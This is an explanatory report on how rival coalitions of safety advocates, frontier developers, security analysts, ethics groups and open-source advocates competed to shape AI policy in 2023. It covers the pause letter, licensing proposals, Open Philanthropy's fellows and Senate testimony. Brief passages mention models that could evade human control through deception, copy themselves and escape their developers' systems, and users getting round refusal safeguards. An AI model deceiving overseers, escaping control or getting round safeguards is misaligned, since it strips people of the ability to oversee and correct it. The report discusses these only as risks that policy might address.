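# How rival coalitions competed to shape AI policy in 2023

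## What was the 2023 AI policy window, and who competed to fill it?

The 2023 AI policy window was a period of about a year in which governments in Washington, London and Brussels made their first major decisions about advanced artificial intelligence. It opened on 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It arguably ended in December 2023, when negotiators for the European Union agreed on the outline of the AI Act, a law covering AI across the whole economy. During that period, officials who had given AI little thought wanted policies quickly, and several rival camps offered them.

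The change was abrupt, at least in Washington. Between 2017 and 2019, members of Congress posted 1,477 Twitter messages about AI, or roughly one per member per year, while the public posted nearly five million (Schiff, 2024, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*).

### How a policy window works

The term comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who tried to explain in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the federal government takes up some ideas and ignores others. Kingdon thought governments rarely follow the textbook order of noticing a problem, working out possible solutions and choosing the best one. His alternative, the multiple streams framework, has three streams of activity that run more or less independently.

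*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) gives the current definitions. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The political stream contains the conditions that make leaders willing or unwilling to act, such as elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short opportunity to join the three streams, a step scholars call "coupling".

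Kingdon called the people who do this coupling policy entrepreneurs. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote his definition in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*: "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". Policy entrepreneurs need not be in business or hold office. They spend time and reputation on a favoured proposal, and when a suitable problem turns up, they argue that their proposal solves it.

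Kingdon's claim about preparation rests on the fact that attention moves faster than policy proposals develop. Attention can jump to a new problem within weeks, but a proposal for major change can take years or decades to become acceptable, because other specialists have to criticise it, amend it and get used to it, a process Kingdon called softening. By the time a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", as Kingdon put it in a line quoted in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018). Advocates with a proposal ready have a chance, but even they usually lose, because most windows close before anyone can exploit them (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

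Cairney lists several exceptions to this slow softening process that matter for 2023. Governments can import a proposal that specialists in another country have already softened. Advocates who are getting nowhere in one institution can try a friendlier one. In a severe crisis, old ideas and their supporters may lose their standing. He also notes that Kingdon based the theory on the US federal government, which is so large that a policy entrepreneur has to wait for an opportunity, like a surfer waiting for a wave. In smaller systems, one well-placed person can sometimes help create the opportunity.

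The framework is also easy to misuse. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work or later chapters on the framework, and judged that only 334 of them applied it. Hindsight is a particular danger because almost any policy a government adopts resembles some earlier proposal, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that the proposer caused it. A better case would show that the proposal existed before the window opened and trace how it got from its advocates to the officials who wrote the final text.

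### The three streams in 2023

The launch of ChatGPT made AI a problem for policymakers. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats it as a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible occurrence that pulls attention to an issue. It was an unusual one, because people did not agree on what the problem was, as they would after an oil spill. Depending on who was describing it, a popular chatbot could mean job losses, cheating in schools, discrimination, faked election videos, Chinese military power or human extinction.

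Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, which means that people can reasonably describe the same problem in more than one way. More evidence doesn't settle which description officials should adopt, and much of the 2023 contest was over that choice. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that one Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The topics ranged widely, from general rules for AI to the future of journalism and election deepfakes. Twenty-one people testified, and Leach found that industry voices overwhelmingly dominated.

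Some governments had more developed AI policy proposals than others. The European Union already had a full draft law, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. In the United States, the White House had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips to China that month. But nobody in Washington had a detailed bill for general-purpose models that Congress had become familiar with over several years. The UK government preferred light regulation and had few mechanisms for implementing it.

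Politics differed just as much between the three capitals. Republicans took control of the US House of Representatives in January 2023 while Democrats kept the Senate, which made a major law hard to pass and presidential action more attractive by comparison. In Britain, Rishi Sunak had been prime minister only since October 2022 and was looking for an international role for the country. European legislators wanted to finish their AI law before the elections of June 2024. Each capital therefore had its own policy window, and the European one had been partly open since 2021.

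The main events ran as follows.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **26 January 2023:** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, issues an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
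- **29 March 2023:** The British government publishes a white paper favouring light regulation through existing regulators.
- **4 May 2023:** Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before the Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
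- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act.
- **18 July 2023:** Meta releases Llama 2, a model that most people and companies can download and modify.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **13 September 2023:** Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer holds the first of his closed-door AI forums.
- **17 October 2023:** The Commerce Department tightens its chip restrictions.
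- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **9 December 2023:** European negotiators announce a provisional agreement on the AI Act.

### Five loose coalitions

Three of the concerns that drove the contest were older than ChatGPT. Schiff sorted messages about AI into frames, ways of describing an issue that make some causes and remedies look natural. In the 2017–2019 messages from Congress, 417 used an innovation frame, 413 an ethics frame and 187 a frame of competition with rival countries. He notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later. By 2023, five groupings were visible, each with its own account of the problem.

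| Coalition | Main worry | Preferred remedy | Typical organisations | Government body most open to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Catastrophic misuse of advanced AI, or loss of control over it | Outside testing, licensing, for some a pause | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Centre for the Governance of AI | British prime minister's office |
| Frontier developers (companies training the most capable models) | Dangerous future models, and rules that would hold back their products | Voluntary commitments, testing standards, for some licensing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | White House |
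| National-security officials and analysts | China catching up with or overtaking the United States | Export controls on chips, public investment | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND, Special Competitive Studies Project | National Security Council, Commerce Department |
| AI ethics groups | Discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation, corporate power | Audits, enforcement of civil-rights law, bans on some uses | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute, Algorithmic Justice League | Federal Trade Commission, European Parliament |
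| Open-source advocates | Rules that only large companies could afford to follow | Exemptions for open models, regulation of uses | Hugging Face, Mozilla, Meta | French government |

The last column is the least precise because most of these groups had access to more than one institution, and the White House in particular listened to nearly everyone.

Some of them were also "coalitions" only in a loose sense. A stricter definition comes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, a rival account of how policy changes. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes his definition, which requires members to share a belief system, made up of basic values, assumptions about causes and perceptions of the problem, and to "show a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. A shared opinion isn't enough, and neither is a one-off alliance between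 people who want the same clause for different reasons.

Most of the five probably do not meet that standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint body for frontier developers, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, but they were also commercial rivals with different views of how dangerous their products might become. Open-source advocates included both small software projects and Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, and their interests coincided on one question but not obviously on many others.

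In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) expect beliefs about a new issue to be fluid and fragmented, since participants have not yet worked out what they think about specific policy instruments. Cooperation may then depend on common opponents, trust or material interest as much as on shared conviction. Earlier work they cite predicts "coalitions of convenience", a phrase that fits 2023 better than Sabatier's definition does.

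The coalitions also shared members. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all ran frontier developers and signed the extinction statement that safety advocates had organised. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Jason Matheny is even harder to assign to one coalition. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of early thinking about catastrophic AI risk, then directed a research agency for the US intelligence services and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2023 he was running RAND and serving as a trustee of a body that could appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Helen Toner worked at the centre Matheny had founded and sat on OpenAI's board.

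Some people even crossed the divide between safety and ethics, which participants often treated as the bitterest in the field. Marc Rotenberg, who led the rights-focused Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the March pause letter, and his group filed a consumer-protection complaint against OpenAI the same month. The divide had looked less important a few years earlier. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) put "ethics and safety" under one heading and listed the AI Now Institute alongside the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed that the two communities cooperate on policies they could both support, such as limits on military AI, without first agreeing on their reasons.

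Developers had a further advantage because they could act across the streams that Kingdon's theory treats as separate. A company such as OpenAI could release the product that created the problem, propose a remedy and then discuss it with senators. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, call actors with roles across streams and stages of policymaking "super policy entrepreneurs". Such access is distinct from preparation, which makes it harder to credit preparation with the result.

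### Why legislators were open to persuasion

The rival coalitions were competing for an audience that had not yet made up its mind. The best evidence for this comes from state legislatures just before the 2023 window. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, then traced four AI measures that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

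Legislators from both parties gave similar answers to the survey's general questions. About 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between stressing AI's benefits for innovation and treating its social and ethical risks as a major concern, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the risks. They agreed less on policy tools. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

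Jacobson and her co-authors attribute the early openness to a lack of settled coalitions, party cues, a clear definition of the problem and an obvious institutional home for AI. Advocates could therefore choose where to place the issue, which they call subsystem shopping. Two Colorado bills show how much this choice mattered. In 2021, a bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers against civil-rights and consumer groups in a fight over racial discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it.

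In Illinois, by contrast, AI regulation became more partisan. A 2019 law passed with support from both parties. It required employers to notify candidates and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race, even though it contained no enforcement provisions. The paper suggests that some of the early agreement may have been "pseudo-consensus", with Republicans accepting notification as a limit on regulation and Democrats accepting it as a first step.

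This study has important limitations. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and the cases include only bills that passed. The research also predates ChatGPT and covers state legislatures, which differ from Congress. Still, the study found that describing AI as a source of new and unfamiliar risks kept both parties engaged, while tying it to racial justice brought out existing loyalties. If the same was true in Washington, safety advocates started 2023 with a framing advantage over ethics groups, regardless of whose evidence or proposals were better.

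### What "decisive" could mean

A coalition's preparation could have been decisive in three ways. It could have set the agenda by getting officials to treat a particular problem as urgent. It could have supplied the adopted text, so that the coalition's own definitions, thresholds or requirements ended up in the law or order. The most demanding standard is that it produced a policy that survives a change of government and continues to affect what companies and agencies do. Preparation was decisive in any of these senses only if things would have gone differently without it.

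Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the question of why issues reach the agenda from why governments never adopt some of the policies that get there. Cairney adds that a window may open for a broad idea but not for any specific solution. His example is "prevention" in British social policy, where ministers enthusiastically backed early intervention in people's lives but said little about how to deliver it.

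Idaho's law on AI in pretrial decisions was another of the four measures that Jacobson and her co-authors traced. Concern about racial bias helped start the debate, but it did not determine what went into the law. Supporters of the 2019 bill began by warning that software for assessing defendants could be racially biased, and the original version required proof that the tools were free of bias. After opponents attacked that requirement, the legislature removed it and unanimously passed a rule opening the tools to public inspection. The head of a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was a central figure in drafting and amending the bill.

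Whether a policy lasts only becomes clear with time. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 at the height of the policy window, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

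## What had AI safety advocates prepared?

In the 2023 policy window, AI safety advocates had public statements about catastrophic risk, written proposals for regulating the most capable models, and people working in or near government. Their best-known statements and proposals came out after ChatGPT, but one large donor had been funding efforts to get people into such positions since at least 2019.

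### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

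The letter also listed policies for governments, with little detail, including new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute published a separate paper of recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the letter. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, but gave no figure. The institute conceded there that the policies would take longer than six months, and hoped the letter would "help channel the political will" for them.

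By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had collected 27,565 signatures for the letter, and the total later passed 31,000. Signatories included Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added false names. Some of the real signatories had reservations about the text, which institute staff had written after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits.

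Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worried about them.

This time the heads of all three companies signed. So did Bengio, Russell, Bill Gates, Representative Ted Lieu and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which helped it avoid the false signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

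The pause letter was politically riskier than the extinction statement because it made a demand that companies could refuse. They did refuse, and no US agency had an obvious power to stop a training run. The extinction statement avoided this risk by asking for nothing specific. Rival chief executives could sign it without harming their businesses, and their signatures made it much harder for officials to dismiss catastrophic risk as a fringe concern. But signatories might favour licensing, a treaty, more research or almost no regulation, so an official persuaded by the statement still needed a policy from somewhere else. Critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms.

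### The licensing proposals

In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at the research organisation RAND, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staff. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. Staff had the plan about a month before Sam Altman's Senate testimony brought licensing to wide public attention. This is solid evidence that Alstott had access to congressional staff, but it doesn't show how many of them read the plan or were persuaded by it.

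The fullest public case came in July, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government might supervise the most capable models. Its 24 listed contributors included people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and other safety groups, as well as universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Contributors did not have to agree with every claim. The companies' involvement is one reason critics suspected regulatory capture.

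The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any existing model had such capabilities, but thought regulators should assume the next generation might.

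They gave three reasons why rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or infrastructure, would not be enough:

- **Unexpected capabilities:** Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users discover others after release. A developer may not know what it is selling.
- **Deployment safety:** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users keep finding ways around the safeguards.
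- **Proliferation:** Using a model costs far less than creating one, so a leak or an open release can put it in many hands. Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites.

If all three are right, a regulator who waits until a model is on sale will act too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development, and they proposed three "building blocks".

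The first proposal was a process for writing safety standards. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society, and the best would become national and international standards, then possibly law. Governments could help by funding the science of testing, which was immature, and by requiring good tests for the systems they bought.

The paper also suggests what the first standards should contain. Before releasing a model, the developer would assess its dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine how the developer could release it. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. If the model had some severe risks but also safe uses,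 the developer might have to check customers' identities or restrict modifications. A model with severe risks that nobody could confidently control would not be released. The developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable.

The second building block is visibility, which means giving regulators enough information to know what companies are developing. Governments could rely on voluntary disclosure, or go further by requiring reports, auditing companies and protecting whistleblowers. A government file on the most advanced models would be a target for spies, so Anderljung and colleagues recommended collecting only what regulators clearly needed and showing it to few people.

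The third and most contentious block is compliance. Companies could start by certifying that they meet the standards, though according to the paper this is unlikely to be enough. A supervisory authority could investigate violations, publicise them, fine companies and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. These measures all come after a company has broken the rules, whereas a licence would let the government intervene beforehand.

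A licence to deploy a model would work roughly like drug approval. The developer would have to show that the product meets the standards before selling it widely. The paper also considers a licence to develop a model, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use it internally without ever selling it. To get this licence, a developer might have to show good security and assess the risks before starting a training run. In remarks that Anderljung and colleagues quote, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, similarly called for "a licensing regime" covering models and the computation behind them, with security guarantees before deployment.

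The paper is more cautious about licensing than Matheny. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that licensing current systems could burden developers more than the danger justifies.

Any such regime also needs a rule for which models it covers. Nobody could reliably predict before training whether a model would be dangerous, so an appendix lists several imperfect options. One is a compute threshold of, for example, 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), which was probably more than any developer had used by then. A threshold is simple, a company can tell in advance whether it applies, and anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more capable models. Someone could also take an open model just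 below the threshold and train it further. Biden's executive order used the same number less than four months later.

By Kingdon's standard, this proposal was late and unfinished. It appeared more than seven months after ChatGPT and did not specify which agency should be in charge. Its contributors disagreed about how to define frontier AI and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for law. But officials could adopt its measures separately, so one who found licensing too drastic could still take the reporting requirements or the testing standards.

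The Future of Life Institute moved towards licensing as well. It and Encode Justice, a youth movement, called for an American licensing system in a letter on 25 October, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which argued that licences could address both present and catastrophic harms. Biden signed his order five days later, so the letter almost certainly came too late to affect its text.

### The grants and the fellows

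The spending on people began much earlier. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has increasingly focused on risks to humanity's long-term future. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

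Open Philanthropy's largest investment in policy expertise was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Matheny founded with its funding. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the first grant, made in January 2019. It argues that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would demand government action more often, and good advice would be valuable because the results might depend on details that nobody could yet foresee.

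This is close to the textbook description of preparing for a policy window, except that Open Philanthropy was preparing advisers and had no particular law in mind. It even worried that CSET might prompt AI regulation too early. In 2019, at least, Open Philanthropy thought heavy government involvement in AI could do harm.

It was also concerned that national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. The argument came from *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report and, according to Matsakis, has funded CNAS. *Frontier AI Regulation* also lists CNAS as an affiliation for two contributors.

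The main grants with public dates and amounts are listed below. The figures for the fellowship and for RAND come from *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, both by Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), and from a later grant notice by Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
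| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the think tank, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | First group of fellows in AI and biosecurity policy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
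| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, research, a graduate school and a China centre |

The CSET grants total almost $102 million, which fits CSET's own figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The RAND gifts were unusual because Matheny, who had moved there from government, could spend them at his discretion. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $14 million on the same terms, which he put towards biosecurity. The first RAND gift in the table came in the same month as Alstott's licensing plan, and the second came in the month of Biden's order, which RAND staff had helped to draft. The timing proves little, since RAND already employed Alstott and Matheny. The grant descriptions do not mention licensing.

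The fellowship put people closer to decisions, though fewer at first than its reputation suggests. Of the 15 fellows in the 2022 group, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, where one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and the other for a Commerce subcommittee.

Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran this first round inside Open Philanthropy and then spun the programme off as a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. As he described it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), fellows with technical knowledge get about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. They and the host offices then choose each other, and Horizon pays the fellows for a year or two. Most earned a base salary of $105,000, well below what technology companies pay. Zwetsloot had seen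 the need for such a programme at CSET, where he found it easier to teach policy people some AI than to take a chance on AI experts who knew nothing about policy.

By autumn 2023, the fellows were working in offices with influence over AI policy. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, relied particularly on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

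RAND and CSET also had more traditional access to policymakers. On 19 September, Alstott and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) hearing on threats to national security.

Safety advocates had experts ready, but they were still building much of their lobbying and advocacy operation. The Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist when Matsakis reported on the field on 20 October, ten days before Biden's order. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which worried about superintelligence, had existed only since August, though it had already met two dozen lawmakers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had begun publishing research in late September.

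### The dispute over the fellows

Many of the people Politico interviewed called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A private donor with strong views on AI and financial ties to AI companies was paying the salaries of people who advised senators on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative dangers instead of rules that would constrain the industry now. Lazzaro agreed and described the operation as an attempt by Silicon Valley to sway the government "quietly from the inside". The practice was legal, and Lazzaro traces it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to cover such salaries.

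Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that Horizon took no policy positions. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and host offices set their own agendas, and that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to use the programme to influence specific policies. Some fellows worked on matters that had little to do with AI catastrophe, such as auditing AI tools for equity or running a federal programme of free Covid tests. Zwetsloot also rejected the idea that former employees of AI companies must be allies of those companies, since some had become quite critical of them.

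Open Philanthropy's justification, which dates back to the 2019 grant, was that policymakers would make better decisions about AI if they had better advice. The charge of secrecy is weaker than the charge of influence, because Open Philanthropy openly invited applications and the Good Ventures grant page names every fellow in the first group along with the host. Still, someone lobbying a senator's AI adviser might not know who paid the adviser.

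Zwetsloot's reply deals with instructions from donors, but donors can also exert influence by choosing which subjects deserve fellowships. A programme that advertises AI and biosecurity posts will probably attract people who already worry about those risks. Horizon was also not fully independent of its original donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about two-fifths of the grants recorded for Horizon from 2022 to 2024. But nobody has to accept a fellow, and senators who did got skilled staff whom they could ignore. The sums were also modest by Washington standards. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

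Blumenthal's office is probably the best place to look for the fellows' influence. A fellow from the safety network was working there when Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), the senators wanted a new regulator and mandatory licences for developers of models like GPT-4. Safety advocates favoured this policy.

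The details match less closely. Blumenthal and Hawley would have required licences for models at the level of GPT-4, which was already on the market, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for existing systems. The senators also wanted licences for face recognition, a longstanding concern of AI ethics groups. Blumenthal could also have got the idea from others, including Altman, who had recommended licensing to his subcommittee in May. Showing that the fellow made a difference to the framework would require a draft, an email or a colleague's account.

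## What did frontier developers ask for?

Frontier developers did not all ask for the same thing in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the government to license the most capable future models, IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Meta wanted to keep releasing its models openly. The companies accepted a set of voluntary promises that year, which did not include licensing. By 2025, OpenAI was asking the federal government for relief from state AI laws.

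### Altman's licensing proposal

Sam Altman made the best-known request on 16 May 2023, when he suggested to Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he raised licensing himself, in his opening statement. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had become a prominent critic of the industry, testified with him.

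Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. He wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Under those standards, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's systems. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the results.

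Jon Ossoff pressed Sam Altman on which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest rule would be a compute threshold, which the government would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and off the cuff he suggested the ability to influence people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. The first example is odd because Altman had already told Josh Hawley that he was worried about existing models manipulating voters, so a persuasion threshold might have covered products that OpenAI was already selling.

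Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies, open-source developers and independent researchers from licensing, though he thought they should still follow some rules and acknowledged that a smaller model could cause great harm. He told Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. The exemption depended on a model's capability, so an open-source project that caught up with the leaders would presumably have needed a licence too. This is one reason critics thought the plan would protect incumbents.

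The licensing proposal would have had little effect on OpenAI's existing business. Altman told Mazie Hirono that he meant it for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and not for current models. He had been less precise with Lindsey Graham, answering yes when asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should be licensed. Altman also rejected the six-month pause. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that safety standards and audits mattered more than a fixed waiting period.

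Altman was vaguer on questions about existing products. Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He replied that creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not commit. He said he did not yet know the right liability rules. He suggested that people should be able to opt out of training and delete their data easily, and left other privacy questions to experts. He did support a few rules that could have applied immediately, including labels on AI-generated images and independent reports on models' accuracy.

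Altman did not offer a draft bill, a number for the threshold or an account of how the agency would get the necessary staff. Congressional staff already knew the idea from Jeff Alstott's plan. But Altman made licensing look politically possible by asking for it in public as head of the company that had started the boom. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Graham soon compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence.

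### The other companies' positions

Montgomery, testifying alongside Altman, disagreed with him. IBM wanted "precision regulation", its term for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government would define the high-risk uses and regulate those most strictly. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system and, for the riskier uses, assess the system's effects, including any bias. Montgomery thought the EU's draft AI Act took much the same approach.

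When Graham asked IBM's Montgomery whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could already deal with many of the problems. She thought some tools might need a licence. Graham could not understand how anyone could call AI transformative and oppose an agency for it. Montgomery later told Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, so IBM's opposition was softer than her exchange with Graham suggested.

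Hirono raised the main difficulty with IBM's approach. The same chatbot can be used to write a joke or commit election fraud, so a regulator cannot easily sort general-purpose models by use. Montgomery reasonably pointed out that a lender who discriminates is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. Existing law could therefore apply to some harms immediately, while a new agency might take years to set up. IBM also had a commercial reason to prefer rules on uses, because it mostly sold AI to other businesses and such rules would fall partly on those customers.

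Microsoft sided with OpenAI and supplied some of the missing detail. On 25 May, nine days after the hearing, it published a white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which divided AI into applications, models and the data centres that run them. Existing agencies and courts would apply existing law to applications. A new agency would license highly capable models, and developers would have to notify it before large training runs, assess the risks and test the models before release. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that ran these models, and "safety brakes" on AI systems that controlled critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. A congressional aide could have turned this proposal into a bill much more easily than Altman's answers.

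Not all companies that worried about catastrophic risks supported licensing. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was at least as worried about these risks as OpenAI, but its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing. When chief executive Dario Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, he concentrated on testing and auditing powerful models, funding the government's work on measuring AI systems, and securing the supply chain for chips and models.

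Meta's position was the hardest to reconcile with Altman's licensing proposal. Meta favoured open release, and withdrawing a licence would not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### The voluntary promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the same eight commitments at the White House on 21 July.

- **Testing:** have their own staff and outside experts look for dangerous capabilities and other flaws before release, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
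- **Information sharing:** exchange information about risks with governments and one another.
- **Security:** protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work.
- **Vulnerability reporting:** encourage outsiders to find and report flaws after release.
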